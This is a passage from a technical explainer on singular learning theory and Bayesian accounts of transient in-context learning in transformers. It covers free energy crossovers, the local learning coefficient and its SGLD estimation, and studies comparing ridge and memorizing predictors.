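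The prior must give w* positive density. Jeffreys' prior, a common default in statistics, is zero at singular points. Watanabe notes that λ is at least k/2 under this prior, so singular solutions lose their advantage. The setting w* must also be at least as degenerate as any other best setting in the region, so none of the others can have a lower LLC.

The most technical condition is *relatively finite variance*. All the best settings in the region must give the same distribution over the data, and the variance of the log-likelihood ratio between the best setting and any other must stay within a constant multiple of the ratio's average. The condition holds automatically if some setting reproduces the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data. It is also not guaranteed in the regression problem, because squared error treats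 each target as a single Gaussian centred on the prediction, whereas the true distribution of a target, given its context, is a mixture of up to T Gaussians.

### The crossover between two regions

Let region S surround a simpler solution and region C a more complex one, with ΔL the loss gap and Δλ the LLC of C minus that of S. Subtracting the two free energies and leaving out the lower-order terms gives the log odds

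$$\ln\frac{P(C\mid D)}{P(S\mid D)} \;\approx\; n\,\Delta L-\Delta\lambda\,\ln n .$$

Carroll and colleagues use this expression to explain why ridge is transient. Setting it to zero gives the crossover point:

$$\frac{n^*}{\ln n^*}=\frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L}.$$

For an LLC gap of 50 and a loss gap of 0.05, the right side is 1,000 and the crossover is at n* ≈ 9,100. This matches the earlier BIC example with 100 extra parameters, since an LLC gap of 50 corresponds to 100 effective parameters, but here both solutions belong to the same network.

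The equation has a second root at n ≈ 1.001. The function n/ln n falls from infinity just above n = 1 to its minimum, e ≈ 2.72, at n = e and then rises, so it takes every value above e twice. The lower root has no meaning for training because the formula is for large n. At a single example, ln n is close to zero and the neglected constants are the largest terms. If Δλ/ΔL is below e, there is no crossover, and the formula gives C the lower free energy at every n.

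This penalty behaves differently from a fixed simplicity prior. The table compares it with a fixed penalty of 456 nats, chosen to give the same crossover.

| Examples | Evidence for C (nats) | LLC penalty (nats) | Log odds of C | Log odds of C with the fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 230 | −225 | −451 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 345 | −295 | −406 |
| 9,118 | 456 | 456 | 0 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 495 | +505 | +544 |

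Under the LLC penalty, the simple strategy's advantage builds up as the data narrow down the settings that still work, whereas a fixed prior gives it an advantage from the start. Here, the odds move towards the simple solution for the first 1,000 examples and then towards the complex one. A broad prior over weights is enough to produce this effect, so no one has to choose a prior that favours simple strategies.

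The turning point at 1,000 examples is also where solution C starts to predict better than S. Adding one example raises a region's free energy by about L + λ/n, which is the expected loss on that example when one averages the predictions over the region's posterior. C's expected loss is therefore lower than S's once Δλ/n falls below ΔL, at n = Δλ/ΔL = 1,000. The posterior still favours S until 9,100 examples, because it depends on the total loss over all the examples so far, including the early ones on which C did worse. Watanabe notes more generally that the region with the lowest free energy need not generalize best.

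The growing penalty also makes the crossover more sensitive to the two gaps. Doubling the LLC gap from 50 to 100 moves the crossover to about 19,800, slightly more than double its original value. Keeping the LLC gap at 50 and reducing the loss gap from 0.05 to 0.0005 moves it to about 1.4 million, an increase by a factor of 155, compared with 100 under a fixed penalty.

The switch is still about as abrupt as with a fixed penalty, because each additional example at the crossover adds about 0.045 nats to the log odds.

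### Internal model selection

The same comparison applies when the parameter space is divided into any number of regions U₁, U₂ and so on, whose total posterior weight is the sum of e^(−F_n(U_i)). A difference of 10 nats in free energy means a factor of 22,000 in probability, so nearly all the posterior usually sits in one region. As n grows, the region with the lowest free energy can change, and the posterior then moves to the new one. This is *internal model selection*. Statisticians ordinarily use the evidence to choose between separate models, but here the same calculation selects a region within a single model's parameter space. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) uses the term "internal models" for the regions where the posterior concentrates.

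The posterior of a regular model narrows gradually around one point as data accumulate. In a singular model, the posterior can jump from one region of parameter space to another. Watanabe argues that these jumps make it hard to tell whether learning is going wrong, since a sudden change of region can be normal.

The jumps can occur only in certain orders. Dividing a region's free energy by ln n gives a straight line in n/ln n, with the region's LLC as the intercept and its loss as the slope. The earlier argument that a simpler strategy does not return therefore still applies for n above e. Chen and colleagues also show that, in a sequence of jumps from one region to the next, each jump must reduce the loss by less per unit of added LLC than the one before, provided that the constant terms are equal.

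Chen and colleagues tested the theory on the pentagon and the hexagon. The LLC gap is 1.5 and the loss gap is 0.0206, and with an estimate of the constant terms the formula predicts a crossover at n = 601. They also sampled directly from the posterior, using ten data sets for each n, and sorted the samples by the shape of their arrows. The dominant shape changed from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 examples. This is good evidence that an asymptotic formula can work at a few hundred examples, though only in a network with 18 parameters and known coefficients. Below about 400 examples, the sorting became unreliable, and Chen and colleagues advise against reading much into the agreement between the formula and the samples there.

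### What the lower-order terms can change

The multiplicity m has little influence. At n = 9,100, ln ln n is only 2.2, so a difference of one in m moves the crossover in the worked example by about 50 data points.

The bounded terms can matter much more. They include the prior's density at the solution and the constant c, which depends on how wide the low-loss region is at a given tolerance. Chen and colleagues estimated only the prior's contribution, assuming that it dominates. Their prior favours small weights, and the hexagon's weights are larger than the pentagon's, so the prior adds 2.75 nats to the hexagon's penalty. This term moves the predicted crossover from about 445 to 601, closer to the switch seen in their samples at 600 to 700.

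A fixed simplicity prior is also a bounded term. If it penalizes C by a further 500 nats, the crossover in the worked example moves from 9,100 to about 19,900 examples. The term λ ln n eventually exceeds any constant, but an LLC penalty of 50 ln n does not exceed 500 nats until about 22,000 examples. Carroll and colleagues assume that the lower-order terms of ridge and dMMSE cancel, and they list this assumption as a limitation of their explanation, especially for small n.

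When two solutions have the same loss, the linear terms in their free energies cancel, and the posterior eventually favours the solution with the lower LLC. With fewer examples, the constant terms can favour the other solution. Suppose that one solution has excess loss w² and another 10⁸w⁴, with LLCs of 1/2 and 1/4. Within a tolerance ε, the first allows an interval of length 2ε^(1/2) and the second an interval of length 0.02ε^(1/4). The first interval is longer until ε falls to 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to roughly a hundred million examples. A Bayesian learner would therefore start with the first solution and later switch to the simpler one, which has the lower LLC.

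*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "Type-B" transition, and uses "Type-A" for transitions in which the loss falls and the LLC rises. Grokking, in which the two solutions have nearly equal training loss, could be a Type-B transition. The theory allows this but does not predict it, because nobody can derive the constants for a table and a rule in a real network, and freely chosen constants could fit a switch at almost any time.

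### Posteriors and gradient descent

Watanabe's theorem describes an integral over every parameter setting in a region, weighted by the prior and the likelihood. Gradient descent follows one path from one starting point and does not measure the volume around a solution. The posterior can shift its weight between two distant regions even if the loss between them is very high, whereas a network has to move through the parameters in between. The formula also has no term for step size or batch size, which affect training.

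The formula may not strictly apply to transient solutions, because it requires a local minimum of the expected loss. A network that leaves the ridge solution may have done so by moving steadily downhill, in which case ridge was not a minimum. The theorem also describes the limit of large sample size n for a fixed network, and Watanabe remarks that even a huge sample is far from infinite for a deep network.

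Lau and colleagues state that the LLC's role in deciding which solutions a learner favours is rigorous only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect that it extends to gradient training. Carroll and colleagues suppose that training follows an unknown principle of "dynamic" internal model selection, in which the loss and the LLC are the main factors. In practice, researchers treat the neighbourhood of a network's current parameters as a small Bayesian model, as in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*. This lets them measure the LLC at any point in training, but whether the network then moves as the posterior would must be tested separately by experiment.

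## A Bayesian model fitted to transformer predictions

If training follows the posterior odds, the odds calculated for a given number of tasks and training steps should predict what the network outputs at that point. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on 72 groups of eleven small transformers, using only the networks' predictions and not their weights.

Their approach is *rational analysis*, which the psychologist John R. Anderson introduced in cognitive science. It explains a learner's behaviour as the best adaptation to its environment, given its goal and computational limits. For a neural network, the environment is the training data, the goal is a low loss, and the limits come from the architecture and training algorithm. Without these limits, a learner in this setting would adopt the memorizing predictor almost at once.

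### Three settings and one measure

In the *balls and urns* setting, a task is an urn that holds m types of ball in fixed proportions. The proportions come from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, under which all possible sets of proportions are equally likely. The transformer sees a series of balls from one urn and predicts the type of the next. After n balls, of which n_k were of type k, the generalizing predictor gives type k the probability (n_k + 1)/(n + m). The memorizing predictor averages the proportions of the T training urns, weighting each urn by the probability that it would produce the observed balls.

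*Linear regression* is the problem from the earlier sections, with ridge and dMMSE as the two predictors. The noise variance is lower, about 0.03 for eight-dimensional tasks instead of 0.25.

In the *classification* setting, a task is an item (a random vector) with a label, 0 or 1. A sequence contains noisy copies of several items with their labels and ends with a query, another noisy copy of one of those items. The generalizing predictor compares the query with the items in the context and averages their labels, weighted by similarity. The memorizing predictor, a clear example of in-weights learning, ignores the context and compares the query with all T stored items.

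Each transformer had one attention head per layer and trained for 100,000 steps at a constant learning rate. Each group of eleven runs used the same context length, task dimensionality and width of the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Within a group, the number of tasks, T, ranged from 4 to 4,096, and runs with more tasks included the tasks of the runs with fewer. The results of each group form a *map*, a grid with T on one axis and training steps N on the other.

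To place a network on the map, Wurgaft and colleagues measure its *relative distance* from the two predictors. Let h, G and M be the predictions of the network, the generalizing predictor and the memorizing predictor on the same sequences, and let d be a distance between predictions. Then

$$d_{\text{rel}}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{d(h,G)-d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right).$$

The value is 0 if the network matches G and 1 if it matches M. In regression, d is the mean squared error. In the other settings, it is a symmetrized Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures in nats how much one probability distribution differs from another. The researchers set the occasional value outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest limit.

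Each predictor can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its predictions. With squared error, the relative distance then measures how far along the line from G to M the point nearest to the network lies. It doesn't measure how far the network is from the line.

This explains part of the disagreement over the task diversity threshold. Raventós and colleagues found that the distance to ridge shrank with training when T was above the threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues see the same in their regression networks at T = 256 and 512, but the distance to dMMSE shrinks even faster, so the relative distance rises towards memorizing. Suppose the squared distance from the network to ridge falls from 0.05 to 0.04, its squared distance to dMMSE falls from 0.06 to 0.045, and the squared distance between the two predictors is 0.03. The relative distance then rises from 0.33 to 0.42 although the network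 has moved closer to ridge. Both groups correctly describe the same kind of trajectory, but the runs end before showing whether the network would ever turn away from ridge, and a rising relative distance is only indirect evidence that it would.

### Deriving the posterior

The derivation starts with the set Θ_Q of all weight settings that make the network behave exactly like predictor Q, where Q is G or M. Every setting in this set gives the training data the same probability. The posterior probability of Q is therefore proportional to the probability of the data under Q times the prior probability that the weights lie in Θ_Q. The first factor leads to a loss term and the second to a complexity term, and Wurgaft and colleagues make an assumption about each.

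The assumption about loss is that the network's average loss follows a power law as training goes on:

$$L(N)\approx L(\infty)+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} .$$

Power laws like this describe many large training runs. A Bayesian learner extracts everything it can from each example, and a network does not, so the model replaces the number of steps by an *effective sample size*. This is the excess loss A/n^α summed over all steps and divided by L_Q, which stands for the loss that a Bayesian learner would remove in one update:

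$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{L_Q}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{A}{n^{\alpha}}\approx \frac{A}{(1-\alpha)L_Q}\,N^{1-\alpha}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

The approximation replaces the sum with an integral and holds for α below 1. If α is 0.5, taking a hundred times as many steps gives only ten times as much evidence.

The assumption about complexity is that training favours predictors with short descriptions. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(Q) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces Q's predictions. A result in algorithmic information theory, the coding theorem, connects this length to a probability of about 2^(−K). Wurgaft and colleagues weaken the penalty by using the prior

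$$P(Q)\propto 2^{-K(Q)^{\beta}},$$

where the exponent β stands for the difference between the length of a program and the cost of implementing it in a transformer.

Combining the two assumptions gives the log posterior odds of memorizing:

$$\eta(N,T)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(T)-\ln 2\,\big(K_M(T)^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\big).$$

ΔL(T) is the loss gap between G and M on the training tasks. When α = 0 and β = γ = 1, the expression reduces to the earlier nΔL − ΔK, with the number of steps in place of the number of examples.

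Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, but the size of any compressed file that reproduces a predictor is an upper bound. For each predictor, Wurgaft and colleagues bundled the Python code with the arrays it needs, such as the table of stored urns, and stripped out comments and unnecessary spaces. They stored the arrays as successive differences, ran four standard compression programs and took the smallest result. The bundle leaves out PyTorch, the library both predictors use. The size of G's bundle doesn't depend on T, while M's grows roughly in proportion to T because the stored tasks are independent random numbers and hardly compress. The estimate treats all library operations as equally simple, although some may be much harder for a transformer than others. Other measures of complexity can rank strategies differently.

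To estimate the loss gap, they calculated each predictor's loss on sequences from the training tasks. Most of the loss comes from a few early positions in a sequence, which makes an ordinary average unstable, so they split the values into groups and took the median of the group averages.

The last step turns the odds into predictions. The logistic function σ(η) = 1/(1 + e^(−η)) converts η into the posterior probability of M, and the model's prediction for a sequence s is

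$$h_{\text{pred}}(s)=\sigma(\eta)\,M(s)+\big(1-\sigma(\eta)\big)\,G(s).$$

In the earlier one-dimensional regression example, the true task is w = 0.3 and the training tasks are 1 and −1. Ridge estimates 0.29 and dMMSE estimates 1.0. If η = −1, the weight on dMMSE is 0.27 and the mixture estimates 0.48.

### How well the model fits

The formula has three free parameters, α, β and γ. Wurgaft and colleagues fit them separately for each map by minimizing the difference between the mixture and the transformer's predictions. They used 80% of the grid cells for fitting and the other 20% for validation. The same three values therefore apply to all eleven training runs in a map and to all their checkpoints, the saved states of a network at different training steps.

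| Setting | Match with the network's predictions (mean over maps) | Correlation between σ(η) and relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | R² of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Balls and urns | rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |

R² is the share of the variation in the network's predictions that the model accounts for, and a rank correlation measures how similarly two lists are ordered.

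The middle column is weaker evidence than the right-hand column. Ridge and dMMSE make nearly the same predictions when T is large or the context already determines the task, so any mixture of the two fits well in those cases. The relative distance in the right-hand column depends on where the network lies between the two predictors, however close together they are.

Wurgaft and colleagues point out that they didn't fit the model to the relative distances, but its match to those distances is not independent of its fit to the network's predictions. For squared error, the mixing weight that best reproduces a network's predictions is exactly the relative distance, so fitting the predictions comes close to fitting the relative distances too. The correlation of 0.99 shows that a formula with three parameters can reproduce the best weight for each cell across a whole map, but it isn't a second confirmation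 from separate data.

For comparison, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on mixtures of Markov chains and described each network as a weighted average of four algorithms. Two retrieve the stored chains that best match the context, and two estimate the probabilities from the context alone. Within each pair, one counts single symbols and the other counts transitions between symbols. The KL divergence between this direct interpolation of the algorithms and the network's predictions was almost zero.

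This method needs new weights for every combination of T and training time. Wurgaft and colleagues count over 900 weights for many of their own maps, compared with three parameters for the Bayesian formula. Weights fitted to one cell also can't predict the next, whereas the formula gives a prediction for any N and T. This favours the Bayesian model as a compact description. Park and colleagues, however, were asking whether a mixture of known algorithms can describe the network at all. Separate weights for each condition are an advantage for that purpose because they don't impose any law on how the weights change.

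Wurgaft and colleagues also removed the three parameters one at a time. Without β, the complexity penalty was much too severe, and without α, memorization came much too quickly. Removing γ also worsened the fit. The textbook Bayesian calculation, with a penalty equal to the full description length and one unit of evidence per example, therefore fails in these experiments, while the version that fits has a weaker penalty and accumulates evidence more slowly.

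These tests compare the formula only with reduced versions of itself. Most of a typical map is two regions, memorizing at small T and generalizing at large T, separated by a slanted boundary that moves during training. Other smooth formulas with three parameters might reproduce the same boundary without using description length.

### What the parameters absorb

The exponent α is supposed to describe the network's loss curve, but it is estimated by fitting the model to the network's predictions. A good fit therefore doesn't test the power law that motivates α. An independent test would be to measure the exponent of each loss curve and use that value in the formula without refitting it.

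The justification of the effective sample size is also loose. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the sum as the loss that training removes in N steps, but each term, A/n^α, is the excess loss that remains at step n. A network that learns slowly has a larger excess loss at every step, so the formula gives it a larger effective sample than one that learns quickly. One could defend the formula by assuming that each example changes the network in proportion to what the network still has to learn, but the derivation rests on a different assumption. It is safer to treat N^(1−α) as an empirical form that works.

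The parameter γ has a more serious problem. It contains L_Q, the loss of a predictor, although the model treats it as constant. If each predictor has its own L_Q, its total loss over the effective sample is N_eff × L_Q, and L_Q cancels. What is left is the same for G and M, so the evidence for memorizing disappears completely:

$$N_{\text{eff}}L_Q=\frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha}\quad\text{for both } Q=G \text{ and } Q=M.$$

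The formula works only if both predictors share one reference loss. This assumption is reasonable because there is one network and one training history, but it doesn't follow from the derivation. A shared reference loss should also change with T, because dMMSE's loss rises with the number of tasks it must distinguish. Holding γ fixed over eleven values of T ignores this change. The good fit suggests that the error is small or that β compensates for it.

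β has the largest effect on the shape of the switch. The earlier calculation showed that a Bayesian learner with a complexity gap of hundreds of nats switches almost instantly, whereas networks take a long time. Slower evidence alone cannot remove this conflict. Suppose that G compresses to 4,000 bits, that M with 64 stored tasks compresses to 20,000, and that α is 0.5. With β = 1 the complexity gap is about 11,000 nats, and the posterior probability of M rises from 10% to 90% while the number of steps grows by less than 0.1%. With α = 0 the window would be half as wide. With β = 0.4, the gap shrinks to 17 nats, and the same rise takes about two-thirds more steps.

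A gradual switch therefore requires a complexity penalty of a few tens of nats at most, far below the size of the compressed files. The compressor determines which predictor is more complex and how the difference grows with T, while β sets how strongly that difference counts. When β is below 1, K^β is also no longer a code length. There are about 2^K programs of length K, so giving each a probability proportional to 2^(−K^β) makes the total infinite, which violates the Kraft inequality. The prior still works for two predictors, but unlike the universal prior it resembles, it cannot extend to all possible programs.

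This account also differs from singular learning theory, where the penalty grows with ln n. Here the penalty stays the same throughout training because the sets Θ_G and Θ_M are constant and include only weights that implement a predictor exactly. Few networks implement dMMSE exactly, and where none do, the corresponding set is empty. The argument therefore needs some tolerance, and the learning coefficient determines how that tolerance should depend on the amount of data.

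In the classification maps with 16-dimensional items, the complexity estimate failed. The network memorized strongly at small T, but the two compressed bundles were about the same size there, so the formula did not favour memorizing. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of G's code by five in these three maps and obtained a good fit, though the model still underestimated memorization at some small values of T. They infer that storing a few items is much simpler for a transformer than copying a label from the context. That seems likely, but the correction is in effect a fourth free parameter, and they chose it after seeing the network's behaviour. The case also shows that compressed size can be a misleading measure of which strategy is simpler for a transformer. This matters more than an error in scale because adjusting β cannot correct it.

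### The excluded steps and the two candidates

At N = 0, the evidence term is zero and the formula gives nearly all the weight to the generalizing predictor, which would imply that an untrained network performs ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues avoid this by applying the model only after a certain amount of training, which they call the *two-hypotheses threshold*. To find it, they mix G and M using the relative distance as the weight and measure how much the mixture differs from the network. The threshold is reached when this difference exceeds its minimum by at most 20% of the range between its lowest and highest values (10% in regression).

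This is a sensible way to define where the model applies, but it limits what the fit can show. It excludes the period in which the network first learns to generalize. The formula explains why ridge beats dMMSE early in training, given that the network uses one or the other, but it doesn't explain how a network gets from random weights to ridge. The filter also selects checkpoints at which some mixture of G and M already describes the network well, so the fitted formula only has to find the right mixture.

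A third candidate could cover part of the gap. In regression, the networks pass through an early stage in which they always predict the average, a strategy simpler but less accurate than ridge. A posterior over all three candidates could move from this constant prediction to ridge and then to dMMSE. The experiments of Park and colleagues already require four candidates. Wurgaft and colleagues expect the extension to be straightforward but didn't carry it out.

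The researchers derived G and M from the task design as Bayes-optimal solutions and did not construct them to resemble the networks, which strengthens the result in one respect. But a network at an intermediate stage could be computing something else, such as a blurred version of dMMSE that pulls only weakly towards the stored tasks, and the relative distance would still place it between G and M. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that neither G nor M alone explains the networks well at intermediate values of N and T. Rival accounts, such as Turnbull and Simon's sequence of increasingly complex terms, also differ most from a mixture at these values.

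The fit also worsens late in training. Under the formula, a network whose loss gap is positive should end up fully memorizing, but with a constant learning rate the networks often levelled off partway, which is hard to reconcile with a posterior. Wurgaft and colleagues found that gradually reducing the learning rate can bring a network closer to the predicted curve, and they loosely compare this to slow cooling in random sampling algorithms. But in one regression experiment, the remedy worked when the learning rate took 500 steps to reach its starting value and failed when it took 5,000, and longer training sometimes brought the plateau back.

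### Behaviour and mechanism

The model predicts a network's output but does not describe how the network produces it. The same output could come from two separate circuits that each compute one predictor and have their results added, or from a single circuit that interpolates between stored tasks and a general rule. The fit also does not mean that any quantity inside the network corresponds to the posterior odds.

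The strategies may also depend on each other in ways that a posterior does not allow for. In their later study of image labelling, Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning shares some circuits with the strategy that eventually replaces it. In their set-up, in-context learning could not emerge quickly on its own, and appeared only because the other strategy was slowly developing at the same time. In a Bayesian comparison, the candidates are fixed alternatives, so removing one leaves more probability for the rest. In these networks, removing the slow strategy would take away what the fast one needs. A model could fit the two behavioural curves very well and still wrongly predict the effect of removing the slow strategy.

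There is still a good argument for studying behaviour first. Many mechanistic explanations of transience involve *induction heads*, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current item and copy what followed it. But Wurgaft and colleagues observed transience on the urn task in one-layer transformers, which never develop induction heads. An explanation based on induction heads cannot cover this case, whereas the same trade-off between loss and complexity fits all three settings. This makes it more likely that something common to the settings drives the switch. Showing that this common factor is a simplicity prior still requires evidence from interventions, such as changing a strategy's complexity while holding its loss gap fixed.

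### Choosing a hypothesis within one context

The model's mixing weight depends on N and T and is the same for every sequence given to a particular network. A full Bayesian treatment would also update the weight using the context, which is evidence about whether sequences come from the T stored tasks or from the broad distribution.

In the regression example with training tasks at 1 and −1, a context of ten pairs with x = 1 and y = 0.3 is about 5,000 times as probable under the Gaussian prior as under the two stored tasks. A learner that left training with equal odds on the two predictors and then updated on this context would reduce the weight on dMMSE to about 0.0002 and estimate 0.29. The fitted model keeps the weight at 0.5 and estimates 0.65. The two versions differ most on unfamiliar tasks, but Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their model only to sequences from tasks seen in training.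 They call tests on new tasks an important next step.

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) studied selection within a context in *In-Context Occam's Razor*. They trained a transformer on sequences from two kinds of Markov chain. In an order-1 chain the next symbol depends on the current one, and in an order-3 chain it depends on the last three. For each sequence they picked one of the two orders with equal probability and drew new transition probabilities at random.

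Any order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which the two older symbols make no difference. An order-3 model can therefore fit an order-1 sequence at least as well as an order-1 model can, so choosing by fit alone would never favor the simpler model. The trained transformer nevertheless behaved like the simpler model on unseen order-1 chains, where its predictions matched the frequencies with which each symbol follows the current one. On unseen order-3 chains, its predictions matched the frequencies with which each symbol follows the last three.

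The Occam factor from MacKay's calculation explains this. With three symbols, an order-1 chain has 6 free probabilities and an order-3 chain has 54, so the penalty on the order-3 family is much larger. No prior preference for simple chains is needed, since both orders were equally common in training.

The training loss is therefore enough to explain the behaviour. The correct posterior over orders gives the best possible predictions for sequences from this mixture, so a network that minimizes its loss will learn to apply it. The network also can't memorize a fixed set of chains, because Deora and colleagues generate new ones throughout training. In the regression problem, by contrast, a network that uses ridge at finite T has a higher training loss than it would with the memorizing predictor. Only a preference for a predictor with higher training loss needs a simplicity bias in the learning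 process itself, and evidence for the in-context razor doesn't support such a bias.

The distinction is harder to draw in a large language model. Deora and colleagues gave GPT-4 strings of bits with answers consistent with both copying the first bit and taking the majority of the second, fourth and fifth. GPT-4 consistently followed the copying rule. If its training text contains many more simple rules than complicated ones, a good predictor of that text should favour copying. But a bias of the architecture or of gradient training towards simple functions could have the same effect, and the two explanations cannot be distinguished from GPT-4's answers alone.

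## Complexity measured in trained transformers

Compressed program size can be a misleading measure of which strategy is simpler for a transformer. Carroll and colleagues instead estimated complexity from the weights of trained networks, using the local learning coefficient (LLC). They asked whether the free energy formula, which weighs n times the loss gap against ln n times the LLC gap, explains why networks in the regression problem pass through ridge before reaching their final strategy. The paper calls this "transient ridge".

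### The detour through ridge

Carroll and colleagues trained 24 transformers from identical starting weights, varying only the number of training tasks, T. For 23 of the networks, T ranged from 1 to 32,768, and the other received a fresh Gaussian task for every sequence (T = ∞). Each network has two layers, four attention heads per layer and 2.65 million parameters, and is wider and shallower than the main networks of Raventós and colleagues. The noise variance is 0.125. Training ran for 150,000 steps of 1,024 new sequences each, without weight decay, and the learning rate rose steadily over the first 50,000 steps before levelling off.

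The task sets are nested because the network with T tasks uses the first T task vectors from a single list. Task 1 is therefore in every set and serves as a common test that is familiar to all the finite-T networks.

Carroll and colleagues compared the networks on this test using *joint trajectory PCA*. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions, or components, along which a set of points varies most. Here, each point is a checkpoint, a network saved at one moment of training. The researchers ran every checkpoint on the same 512 sequences from task 1 and recorded its sixteen predictions for each sequence, which gave a row of 8,192 numbers per checkpoint. They then applied PCA to about 53,000 such rows from all 24 runs together and drew each run as a curve through the leading components.

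The first component follows the loss on task 1, so it roughly measures training progress. The second aligns with the difference between dMMSE and ridge, and depends most on the third, fourth and fifth predictions in a sequence, where the context is still short. This contrast came from the networks' own behaviour, because Carroll and colleagues marked the positions of ridge and dMMSE only after computing the components. The relative distance of Wurgaft and colleagues is instead defined using the two predictors from the start. The first two components cover only 27.5% of the variance, so the networks also differ in many ways that these components don't capture.

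| T | Loss on new tasks during training | Strategy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Lowest within the first 40 steps | dMMSE |
| 6 and 8 | Dips part of the way towards ridge's loss, then rises | dMMSE |
| 16 to 128 | Falls towards ridge's loss, then rises to dMMSE's | dMMSE |
| 182 and 256 | Falls, then rises part of the way | Between the two |
| 362 and above | Falls to about ridge's loss and stays there | Ridge |

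Between T = 16 and T = 128, the curves in the PCA plot bend towards ridge before they turn to dMMSE, and the bend grows with T. Panwar and colleagues had earlier tracked the loss on new tasks, and the bend shows that the networks approach ridge on a training task as well. The bend alone would be weak evidence, since PCA of a random walk also produces smooth turning points, but Carroll and colleagues trust it because the turns coincide with the lowest loss on new tasks.

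That lowest point comes later when there are more tasks, at step 2,570 for T = 16, 9,200 for T = 64, 14,700 for T = 128 and 29,700 for T = 256. The learning rate was still rising at all of these steps, and was almost six times as high at step 14,700 as at step 2,570. The order of the turning points is therefore more informative than the ratios between them.

Three smaller transformers showed the same pattern, with slightly lower task diversity thresholds. Wurgaft and colleagues also found the detour, at moderate T in all three of their settings. Turnbull and Simon found it in a 12-layer transformer with 256 tasks and in random-feature networks, which learn only how to combine a fixed set of features. The behaviour is therefore well established, but these groups did not measure the LLC.

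### Estimating the LLC

The LLC is defined by the volume of near-optimal weight settings, which nobody can compute directly in a network with millions of parameters. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the LLC by perturbing the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rises.

The procedure starts at the trained weights w* and repeats a noisy gradient step many times:

$$\Delta w=-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(n\beta\,\nabla \ell_m(w)+\gamma\,(w-w^*)\Big)+\text{Gaussian noise of variance }\epsilon .$$

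Here ℓ_m is the loss on a random batch of m sequences. The gradient pulls the weights towards low loss, the noise pushes them about, and the γ term draws them back towards w*. The name of this method is *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD). If it works as intended, it visits each nearby setting w with a probability proportional to exp(−nβℓ_n(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²). The estimate is the average rise in loss over the visited settings, multiplied by nβ:

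$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\,\Big(\text{average of }\ell_n(w)-\ell_n(w^*)\Big).$$

Two one-parameter cases illustrate why the scaled rise equals the LLC. With excess loss w², and ignoring γ, the sampled values follow a Gaussian with variance 1/(2nβ). The average rise in loss is then also 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. With excess loss w⁴, the average rise is 1/(4nβ), so the estimate is 1/4. Both estimates match the exponents derived from the volume. A flat direction adds nothing to the estimate because moving along it doesn't raise the loss.

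The result depends on several settings, which Carroll and colleagues held fixed for all their networks:

- The factor nβ, which determines how strongly the sampler avoids higher loss, was 30.
- The step size ε was 0.00005.
- The strength γ of the pull towards w* was 0.01.
- Each batch held 1,024 sequences.
- Eight separate chains ran for 4,000 steps each, and the average used only the last 1,500.

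To choose ε and nβ, the researchers tried a grid of values on a few runs and looked for a range where the estimate no longer changed with ε. Within that range they took the largest workable nβ, because the theory calls for a much larger value, nβ = n/ln n.

The theoretical value of nβ, n/ln n, equals 30 when n is about 150. The estimates therefore describe the loss landscape at a resolution suited to a dataset of about 150 sequences, but the networks trained on 153.6 million. In the earlier example with excess losses w² and 10⁸w⁴, the solution with more low-loss volume at a coarse tolerance had less at a fine one, so a ranking at nβ = 30 may not hold at larger values.

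The pull towards w* also has almost no effect at these settings. It acts at a rate of εγ/2 per step, so it needs about four million steps to matter, but a chain has only 4,000. Where the loss is flat, the chain's length therefore determines how far the samples move from w*.

### Results for the three regimes

The free energy formula gives a different prediction for each range of T, depending on how much lower dMMSE's loss is and which solution has the lower LLC.

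| Tasks | Predicted loss of dMMSE | Predicted LLC of dMMSE | Predicted course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Much lower than ridge's | Lower than ridge's | Straight to dMMSE |
| Intermediate | Lower | Higher | To ridge, then to dMMSE, later for larger T |
| Many | Slightly lower | Much higher | To ridge, without leaving it before training ends |

The losses match these predictions. Carroll and colleagues calculated the two predictors' losses directly from their formulas, and the gap between the losses shrinks as T grows. The trained networks also reach losses close to those of the predictor they resemble.

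The LLC is harder to obtain because the formulas for ridge and dMMSE have no weights to perturb. Carroll and colleagues therefore measured it only in networks at the end of training, using the T = ∞ network to represent ridge and the low-T networks to represent dMMSE. The LLC of the low-T networks rises with T and exceeds the ridge value from about the point where the detour begins. The LLCs of the large-T networks converge to the ridge value.

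This crossing is the best evidence in the study because the result could have contradicted the explanation. The researchers calibrated the sampler to give stable estimates, not to match the training curves, so dMMSE's LLC could have stayed below ridge's throughout.

The agreement is weaker above T = 32, where the LLC of the memorizing networks levels off. A network that stores T task vectors should become more complex as T rises from 32 to 128, because it has four times as much to store. Carroll and colleagues call the plateau surprising and suggest that the networks may approximate dMMSE incompletely. In a parallel case, transformers trained on Markov chains could memorize only a subset of their training chains once there were about 256 or more, according to *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026). The complexity of a network that stores only some of its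 tasks would stop rising with T.

The estimator could also be responsible. A network that always predicts zero has a squared error of about 8.1 on this problem. With nβ = 30, an LLC estimate much above 240 would mean that the perturbed networks do worse than always predicting zero. Large differences in complexity could therefore appear as small differences between estimates near 240.

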